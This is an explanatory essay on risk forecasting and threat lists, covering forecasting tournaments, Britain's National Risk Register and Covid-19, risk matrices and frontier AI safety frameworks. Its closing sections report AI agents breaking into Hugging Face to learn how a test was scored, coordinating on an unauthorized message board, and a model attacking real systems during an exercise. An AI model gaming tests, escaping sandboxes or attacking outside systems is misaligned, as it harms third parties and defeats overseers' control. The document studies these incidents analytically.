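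The forecasters then gave probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012, and could revise each probability until the question closed. The researchers scored forecasts on 85 questions in the first year. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

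People with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training (p < .001), and people with probability training were more accurate than people with scenario training (p = .026). If the two kinds of training were equally effective, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 38. The next table shows average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, for people working alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people in teams.

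| Training | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Probability training helped throughout, while scenario training helped mainly at the start, when forecasters had little information and may have benefited most from considering more possibilities. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two kinds of training changed over time.

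The evidence that probability training works better than scenario training is also much weaker than the evidence that a short course improves forecasts. A later analysis by members of the same team included only people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, probability training improved their scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%, a difference that was not significant. The evidence for training in general is strong, since trained forecasters also did better in the next three years.

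People in the scenario group also learned to make their probabilities add up, and everyone had to give numbers, so the tournament did not compare brainstorming with calculation. Forecasters also didn't have to discover threats, because IARPA had written the questions. A forecaster in a similar tournament in 2001 could have given a good probability for a suicide hijacking only if someone had thought to ask about one.

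One question from the first year shows that an event can take an unexpected form even when it is on the list. Forecasters had to estimate the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for such clashes, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question (lower is better), about the same as a constant forecast of 15%. Untrained individuals did slightly better, at 1.31. One surprise does not show that 20% was a bad estimate. A base rate also has an advantage over a list of scenarios, because it includes clashes that start in ways nobody would have listed.

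Teamwork had a larger effect than training. In the middle two weeks, untrained people scored 0.33 in teams and 0.40 alone (lower is better). Brainstorming studies, by contrast, found that people produce more ideas working alone. The results are compatible because members of the online teams did not have to take turns speaking and could share news and question each other's reasoning. People may do better to list threats alone and estimate their probabilities together.

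### Forecasts over 25 years

Most questions in the tournament closed within a few months, but many decisions about threats depend on what will happen over decades. *Limits of Prediction*, an essay by a CIA analyst, expresses optimism about extrapolating from the present, but compares forecasting a break from the norm, or change over a longer period, to throwing darts.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Experts and well-educated generalists estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that national borders would change. The samples were very small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

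On nuclear weapons, the experts beat both the generalists and a rule that always predicted the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders, the experts had no advantage, and everyone's accuracy declined faster over longer forecasts than it did on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly, so the results show only that some long-range forecasting is possible.

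Forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has a probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance in five years therefore becomes 41% in 25 years. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. An organization that ranks threats over one year and then plans for 25 years can make the same mistake.

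Forecasts of nuclear war show the danger of trusting a good track record too far. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 5% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 10 years, and generalists gave 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better, but the generalists would have scored better if one had been. That single outcome cannot show which group was right about the risk, and neither would years of accurate forecasts about elections. The same caution applies to superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe.

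The choice of scoring rule makes this worse. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens. They score 0.98 and 0.81 on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, so both look about equally bad. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such cases, which penalizes forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The penalties would be 4.6 and 2.3, so the forecaster who said 1% would be penalized twice as heavily. This gives forecasters a better incentive, but it still does not show which probability is right before the catastrophe happens.

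### Turning scenarios into questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would describe several very different futures, then write groups of short-range questions about them. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), the questions should "give early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge".

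In the Covid-19 example, the world might control the virus quickly and return to normal, or the pandemic might last for years and reverse globalization. Nobody can forecast the state of globalization in ten years with much confidence, but forecasters can estimate how likely it is that, say, international air travel will recover to a certain level by next summer. If the estimates begin to favor one future, a government can start preparing for it before the forecast events occur.

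The 9/11 Commission's four-step method also starts with scenarios and then identifies signs to watch for. Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal adds a probability for each sign, so planners can calculate how much seeing it should change their estimate of the scenario's probability. Suppose planners give a scenario a 10% chance, and a sign is four times as likely to appear if the scenario is coming true than if it isn't. When the sign appears, the scenario's probability should rise to about 31%. A sign that is equally likely either way should leave the probability unchanged, however alarming it looks. Suspects at flight schools would have been useful evidence of a hijacking plot only to the extent that they were more likely to be there if a plot existed.

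There is some indirect evidence for combining the two methods. For the tournament's second year, the Good Judgment Project merged the scenario and probability modules, and people who took the merged course were again more accurate than people without training. But they answered questions that IARPA had chosen. Scoblic and Tetlock's planners would have to choose their own questions, which would cover only the futures they had thought of.

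## Britain's National Risk Register and Covid-19

The British government has combined scenarios with probabilities since 2005, when officials first drew up a classified National Risk Assessment. They describe possible emergencies, estimate how likely each is and how much harm it would do, and use the results to guide national and local planning. Since 2008 they have also published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. From the start, they ranked an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency risk, but the pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and the government almost entirely abandoned its only pandemic strategy as soon as the disease arrived.

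### How officials write and score an entry

Officials can't describe every possible flood or epidemic, so they group similar events and choose one reasonable worst-case scenario to stand for the group. Under guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk. Applying this standard to every risk keeps officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died. Officials left out scenarios they considered too unlikely. In 2014 and 2016, the cutoff was a one in 20,000 chance of happening within five years.

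They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. On the current scale, set out in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), the likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Officials assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. To score impact, they consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and the most severe kinds determine the score. The two scores place the scenario on a grid called a risk matrix.

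The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, recounts in *Module 1 report* (2024) that a new health secretary learned in 2018 that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. A 3% annual chance is about 14% over five years, which would score 4 on today's scale.

However, the two figures describe different events. The 3% counts all three pandemics, none of which killed anywhere near 750,000 people in Britain. Multiplying the figures gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is too high because most pandemics are milder than the worst case. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's table, officials took the probability from one row and the damage from another.

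### Two entries for infectious disease

Before 2020 the national assessments had two main scenarios for human disease, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other emerging infection. Hallett compares their assumptions:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
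| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

The health department modeled the emerging disease on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed case in the UK. Its expert committee had called such an outbreak "likely" and "probable", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. However, the UK government's 2015 public register, *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, described the probability of another influenza pandemic as high and the likelihood of a new disease spreading to the UK as low.

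In one pre-Covid description of the emerging-disease scenario, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) also released, the infection spreads among patients, relatives and hospital staff until infection control stops it. The writers noted that a new airborne disease could spread in a sustained way, but they used this to argue for careful infection control in hospitals and did not describe what would happen if that control failed.

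The two scenarios led to separate preparations. The 2011 influenza strategy assumed that nobody could contain a new virus abroad or on its arrival in the UK. Planners aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, while healthy people carried on with normal life as far as possible. For emerging diseases, England's health service had four centers for airborne infections, with two beds each. Officials also referred repeatedly to a national plan for SARS, but Hallett asked to see it and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

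Officials also rehearsed the scenarios separately. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, they imagined an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. They drew up 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and did not complete the ones on South Korea and quarantine.

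Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. They concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. In February 2017 ministers asked officials to plan for pandemics with different characteristics and to consider "more radical measures" against transmission. The board responsible for the follow-up left both out of its work plan, and it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

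### List, likelihood, impact or use?

Hallett first criticizes the government for relying too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. She says it made a fundamental error by leaving out a scenario in which another new pathogen caused a pandemic. She rejects the defense that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan", because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that her unit did not have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios.

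The register had no entry for a coronavirus pandemic because officials grouped all pandemics together and assumed that influenza could represent them. This was a mistake in drawing up the list. The cutoff for unlikely events does not explain the omission. Two dangerous new coronaviruses had appeared within about ten years, so even a cautious analyst might have given a coronavirus pandemic a 1% chance in five years, which is 200 times the cutoff.

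The influenza entry gave a reasonable idea of how often pandemics come and how many people they can kill. If the 2009 flu pandemic and Covid-19 count as well, there have been five pandemics in about 125 years, or about 4% a year. The 2015 register estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill 20,000 to 750,000 people, and the Covid-19 toll falls within that range.

However, officials left the effects of the government's own response out of their impact estimates. In 2022 they noted that lockdown had partly caused a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020, and that their assessments still did not fully cover the risks of such measures.

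The most damaging mistake was how planners used the death toll. Officials had deliberately calculated it without countermeasures, because their effect would depend on the virus. That made it a sensible starting point for estimating how many deaths each countermeasure could prevent, but planners prepared mainly to manage the deaths. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned from 2013 that officials made only patchy use of the assessment in decisions about prevention. The assessment covered probability and harm, as in the example of threats A, B and C, but not loss averted.

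Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had an obvious interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, although he had been responsible for it for 18 months. But his predecessor agreed with him, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, partly agreed but said the country also needed a plan for when prevention fails. South Korea's experience also gives this view some support. After MERS, it built up isolation beds and a laboratory network that could expand testing quickly, and in January 2020 it began finding and isolating cases early.

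A scenario for a coronavirus pandemic might have led British planners to the same measures, since they already expected contact tracing to control a small outbreak. They would still have had to act on the scenario, and after Exercise Cygnus they did not fix even the problems they had found in their preparations for influenza.

In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government, recommended that likelihood should not be the main basis for priorities. Hallett agrees that likelihood should carry less weight. This resembles the Japanese government committee's advice after Fukushima, and is equally hard to follow as a general rule. The register is weak evidence for the advice, since officials had ranked a pandemic first and its likelihood was not low. The early weeks of the outbreak provide better evidence. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental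 reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, then the head of the civil service, thought ministers and officials were slow to act because they focused too much on how likely the worst case was.

### Why a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

A matrix can put risks in the wrong order even if the list is complete and every estimate is correct. Suppose officials use the register's likelihood bands, give an impact score of 4 to events that kill 200 to 1,000 people, and give a 5 to events that kill more. The risks and the impact bands are invented:

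| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 24% | 900 | 4 | 4 | 216 |
| Fire | 6% | 1,100 | 4 | 5 | 66 |

The fire ranks above the flood, although the flood has more than three times the expected deaths. The flood is four times as likely, but this doesn't affect the ranking because both likelihoods fall in the same band. The fire ranks higher because its death toll, though only a little larger, falls in a higher band.

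Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. He also showed that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a grid of four cells. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 is high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium because it is high on one scale, but multiplying the two gives only 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its product is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low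 one, so a manager who used the ratings to choose between them would always choose wrongly.

Redrawing the grid cannot remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, while the cell edges are horizontal and vertical. Some curves will therefore always pass through cells with different ratings.

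Cox proved that a risk matrix meeting three modest conditions must give the bottom rating to every cell in its lowest likelihood band, however severe the harm. The conditions are that any risk with the top rating is larger than any risk with the bottom rating, that a small change does not move a risk straight from bottom to top, and that equal risks get equal ratings as far as possible. Emergency planners who want rare catastrophes to stand out therefore have to break one of these conditions.

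Wide bands cause only limited ranking errors if each band starts at the same multiple of the one before. The register's likelihood bands each start at five times the level of the previous band. If the impact bands grew at the same rate, and officials ranked risks by the sum of the two scores, a risk could outrank another with at most five times its expected harm, except when either risk fell in the open-ended bands at the extremes.

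Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix with even wider bands on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, which is the situation Cox warned about, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right categories. The lowest category, however, covered a thousandfold range of risk. The matrix ranked infections in the wrong order only after the researchers added invented cases that fitted the trend in the data. They recommend using a matrix to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

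Risk consultants also defend the matrix as a way to start a discussion. Talbot (2018) accepts Cox's criticisms but finds matrices effective in workshops, where the conversation can be more useful than the rating. This is a fair defense of Britain's matrix, which did not cause the failure over Covid-19. Officials had ranked a pandemic first, as a more exact calculation would have. But people in a workshop mostly discuss the entries in front of them. Participants in Alice discussed containing a small outbreak, and those in Cygnus discussed coping with a huge one. Neither exercise led officials to ask how to contain a huge outbreak.

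### The register since 2020

The Cabinet Office, which runs the register, has since replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario. Panels of experts from industry, universities, charities and local services now review the entries. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on July 14, 2026, and lists 95 risks. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a failure of the drinking water supply both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so the matrix doesn't show which is worse.

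Officials still describe a pandemic mainly through one worst case, in which half the population falls ill, though they warn that the true share could be higher or lower. They also maintain stockpiles and response teams that would be useful in many emergencies. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), a separate assessment by the government's health security agency (UKHSA), includes several disease scenarios and so covers some of the range that Hallett asked for.

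The UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years at more than 25%, according to *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026). A month later, the National Risk Register put the chance of a pandemic at 5% to 25%. The agency may have counted milder pandemics, so both figures could be right, but a local planner who reads both will not know which to use.

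Several of the new entries follow recent events. For example, officials added a large digital failure after the global IT outage of July 2024. Learning from such events makes sense, but SARS led officials to assume that the next new disease would be about as easy to contain.

The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden event. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists AI among 26 such risks. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method, so AI has no position of its own on the matrix. Instead, officials responsible for each sudden risk must explain how AI could make it worse. They note, for example, that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. An epidemic that someone started with the help of AI would also come under an existing entry.

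In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister replied that the science and technology department has a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Government Office for Science has also written five scenarios for AI in 2030. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes them as a way for officials to test their policies.

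This division works well enough when AI makes a familiar threat more likely, because officials can raise the score of an existing entry. A sudden loss of control over AI is harder to place, since it would be an emergency caused by something the government classes as a long-term pressure. If it appears only in the science department's register, local emergency planners who work from the national register will have no scenario for it.

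## Threat lists for frontier AI and the July 2026 break-in

Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, list threats in their safety frameworks. The leading developers concentrate on three or four threats, whereas Britain's register has 95 entries. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, which gives some evidence of how well the lists work.

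### Which threats developers track

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Critical level and a lower one |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Same levels as biological and chemical |
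| Cyber attacks | Tracked | No threshold | Critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| AI that undermines human control | Under research | One threshold | Lower level only |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not listed | No threshold | Exploratory critical level |

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm. The harm must be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be something nobody could have caused with the tools of about 2021. It must be immediate or impossible to repair. Finally, OpenAI must be able to test for the capability.

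The last condition is practical, but a danger can be just as serious when nobody can test for it. OpenAI's "research categories" cover several capabilities that fall short of its conditions, including working for long periods without human direction and undermining safeguards. These categories still have some effect. For example, if a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

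The condition about immediate or irreparable harm tends to exclude slow damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six risks step by step from hazard to harm. They include gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, none of which has its own category at OpenAI.

Anthropic comes closer to ranking by expected loss. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses the combination of high potential damage and high likelihood as its main criterion. According to a footnote, the company sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. Anthropic also considers whether AI clearly adds to the danger, whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether there would be enough warning to respond later. The second of these concerns what the work would achieve, much like the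 loss-averted column in the example of threats A, B and C.

Anthropic also uses history as a criterion, giving lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Without that exception, applying this criterion in August 2001 would have meant ranking al Qaeda low.

Anthropic defends its short list by arguing that studying a few threats in depth will produce better safeguards than studying many thinly. The National Research Council gave NASA similar advice about its 2,000 critical items. But with a short list, important threats can end up outside the main process. Anthropic investigates cyber attacks but has no threshold for them. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition of the company's report. He understands the argument that cyber attacks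 are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice.

### Thresholds instead of probabilities

Once developers have chosen their threats, they mostly define capability thresholds instead of publishing estimates of how likely each threat is. A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before the threat became serious. Most of the policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, include these thresholds. Google sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

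OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each tracked category. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. "Critical" models need safeguards even during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified them.

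A capability threshold replaces the probability of a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's table with a yes-or-no question about one of its causes. Developers can test a capability long before any attack, and they can decide in advance what they must do if the result is positive. But the probability of an attack also depends on how many people try. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of building a weapon from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The test result is the same however many amateurs try, but the model adds about one successful attack per century if ten try each year and nearly one a year if 1,000 do.

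Tests can also miss a capability if the testers don't try hard enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. This is a cautious way to handle ignorance, but a reader can't tell from "cannot rule out" whether OpenAI considered the capability likely or unlikely.

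Anthropic also rates risks in words. In February 2026 it called the risk from AI sabotage "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. These phrases roughly rank the risks, but different readers may take them to mean very different odds, as they did with "serious possibility".

### The EU Code and the MIT repository

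The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to identify their models' systemic risks, which must always include weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Jackson and colleagues report that developers must also model how each risk leads to harm, and estimate the risk. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and specialists disagree about what they are.

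OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, partly in response to the Code. The framework covers all four named risks and sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI says it estimates both severity and probability for every risk except manipulation, but it publishes only capability tiers, without probabilities. Most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. The research group SaferAI has built models that give numerical estimates for some threats.

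The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from earlier classifications, is far longer than these short lists. The first version, in 2024, had 777 entries from 43 sources. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap, so the number of entries on a subject partly reflects how many authors wrote about it and how finely they divided it. A team that split one working year equally among 777 entries would have about a third of a working day for each.

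The repository is better suited to checking a short list than to replacing it. A developer can go through the repository, mark the entries its own list doesn't cover, and write down why it left them out. Most omissions will have a good reason. But because the repository is compiled from published lists, it can't reveal a threat that every list has missed.

### Applying STPA to AI

Developers mostly find threats through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that these methods are not systematic enough to give much confidence that no important threat has been missed. Mylius suggests adding systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, diagrams who or what controls each process, and then looks for unsafe control actions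 and their causes.

A filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model shows how STPA differs from older methods:

| Method | Question about the filter | Example of a problem it might find |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can the filter fail? | It crashes or misreads a request |
| HAZOP | What if there are more, fewer or no checks? | Requests arrive faster than the filter can check them |
| Fault tree | What must go wrong for a dangerous answer to get out? | The filter misses the request and the model fails to refuse |
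| STPA | When would blocking, or not blocking, be unsafe? | Staff exempt some users and nobody reviews what they ask |

Something like the last problem has happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in filtering lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An engineer listing the ways a filter can malfunction might miss this, because a filter that isn't running hasn't malfunctioned. A missing control action is one of the standard things to look for in STPA. A HAZOP team might have found the same gap by applying the guide word "none" to the filter's checks, so the methods overlap more than their advocates sometimes suggest.

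Mylius applied STPA to one published AI scenario and found causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. This demonstrated the method but did not compare two teams working on the same problem. The comparisons that Leveson and Thomas cite in STPA's favor come from engineering, not AI. Mylius also describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If they were right, that would be a large benefit for less than ten person-months of work, though important defects are easier to recognize after an incident.

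STPA also depends on the hazards it starts with. In Mylius's example, the analysis assumes that someone has already listed them, so it is likely to be better at finding new routes to a known kind of harm than at identifying new kinds. It can also produce a very long list of questions. The analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe, so a system with 30 control actions gives 120 questions.

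### Can software have a failure rate?

Leveson's objection to probabilities starts from the fact that ordinary software doesn't wear out as hardware does. A pump wears out and breaks at unpredictable times, so engineers can count how often pumps break. Ordinary software does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. When it does something dangerous, the cause is usually a flaw that was in its design or requirements from the start, as in the Mars Polar Lander. On this view, a failure rate for software has no sound basis, which fits Thomas's advice to look for flaws instead of putting probabilities on them.

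The usual reply is that even if a flaw never changes, the situations that trigger it arise with some frequency. A program that mishandles February 29 goes wrong on about one day in 1,461, and an engineer who had never noticed the flaw could estimate that rate from a long enough log. This reply is convincing for software that has run for years in stable conditions. It is much less useful for a new program or one moved to a new setting, which is where Leveson's advice matters most.

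The reply works better for AI models in one respect. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one once. Testers can measure directly how often the dangerous answer appears. But *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers never anticipated. Its failure rate may therefore change while people are using it. Engineers also can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid.

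Wisakanto and colleagues still want to estimate probabilities, but propose a different way of finding what to estimate. Assessors go through four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet) and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how each aspect could contribute to harm through competence or incompetence. For example, an agent with access to a hospital's records might delete them by mistake or skillfully alter them to hide an error.

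The assessors then trace paths forward from the system's abilities and backward from possible harms. They also look for bottlenecks. If an agent knows how to damage a water supply but has no network connection, the missing connection is the bottleneck, and anyone who wants to grant one should first reconsider the risk. The method is meant to find hazards that assessors overlook when they test only the commonly discussed ones. It can still miss an aspect that nobody thought to put in the classification.

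For each path, assessors choose broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures. Broad bands avoid false precision when evidence is weak, but like the bands in Britain's risk matrix, they reliably separate only threats that are far apart. Assessors can't use them to decide which of two closely rated threats should get a team.

### What red teaming can show

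A red team can prove that a failure is possible by producing it once. Anthropic did something similar after one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers edited the record to make that evidence even clearer and ran the model again. Anthropic reports that the model still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, so confusion about the setting was not the whole explanation.

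The experiment does not show how often such attacks happen, because the researchers chose a situation in which one had already occurred. Red teams generally look for the worst cases, so the share of their attempts that succeed is weak evidence about ordinary use. A team may also find nothing because it looked in the wrong places.

To estimate a rate, testers need a sample that resembles real use. Even then, a clean record rules out less than it seems to. If *n* independent tests produce no failure, the upper end of a 95% range for the true rate is about:

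p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, it would fail about 1,000 times a day if it handled a million similar tasks daily.

According to Mowshowitz, a review by Anthropic found 141,006 cases in which a model under test had unintended internet access, and in three incidents a model hacked real websites. That is about one incident per 47,000 cases. With only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. Someone who checked 5,000 of these cases at random would have had a 90% chance of finding none of the three incidents.

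Researchers can extrapolate further if they measure how close each test came to failure, as hydrologists do when they use ordinary river levels to estimate the size of a rare flood. They estimate the probability that a prompt will produce a dangerous answer, rather than only recording whether it did. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a one in 100 chance, even though the researchers may never have seen a dangerous answer.

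This method works only if future prompts resemble the tested ones and the pattern holds beyond the data. An attacker who searches for bad prompts breaks the first assumption. The method also treats each run as separate, which was not true of the runs at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into it to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Between July 7 and 13, the agents used an unauthorized message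 board and coordinated their work over several days.

About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of the findings. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The first reports, which were about stolen solutions, differ slightly, but in both accounts the agents were trying to do well on the test, not to harm Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and Greenblatt, so its findings may not be final.

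Parts of this event were already on published lists. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its entry on cyber attacks that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. This closely matched what happened, but the entry was mainly about criminals using AI and made the point only secondarily. OpenAI listed the capabilities that mattered most, working for a long time without direction and undermining safeguards, only as research categories.

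Google's April 2026 framework includes a threshold for a model stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. Google placed this threshold among its "tracked" levels, which are for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic's February report described eight pathways for sabotage, including a model that escapes and operates on its own, and one that keeps running inside the company without permission. Neither pathway involves a group of agents attacking an outside company to learn how a test works. Mowshowitz finds that many of the pathways require almost cartoonish villainy, while the harm at OpenAI was mostly incidental. The February report did allow for innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings, but the August edition excluded them.

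METR came closest to describing how serious the problem already was. In February and March 2026 it studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found it plausible that agents could launch rogue deployments on a small scale and might have a motive to do so, but did not think they could keep these running if a company tried to shut them down. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehavior across the major companies.

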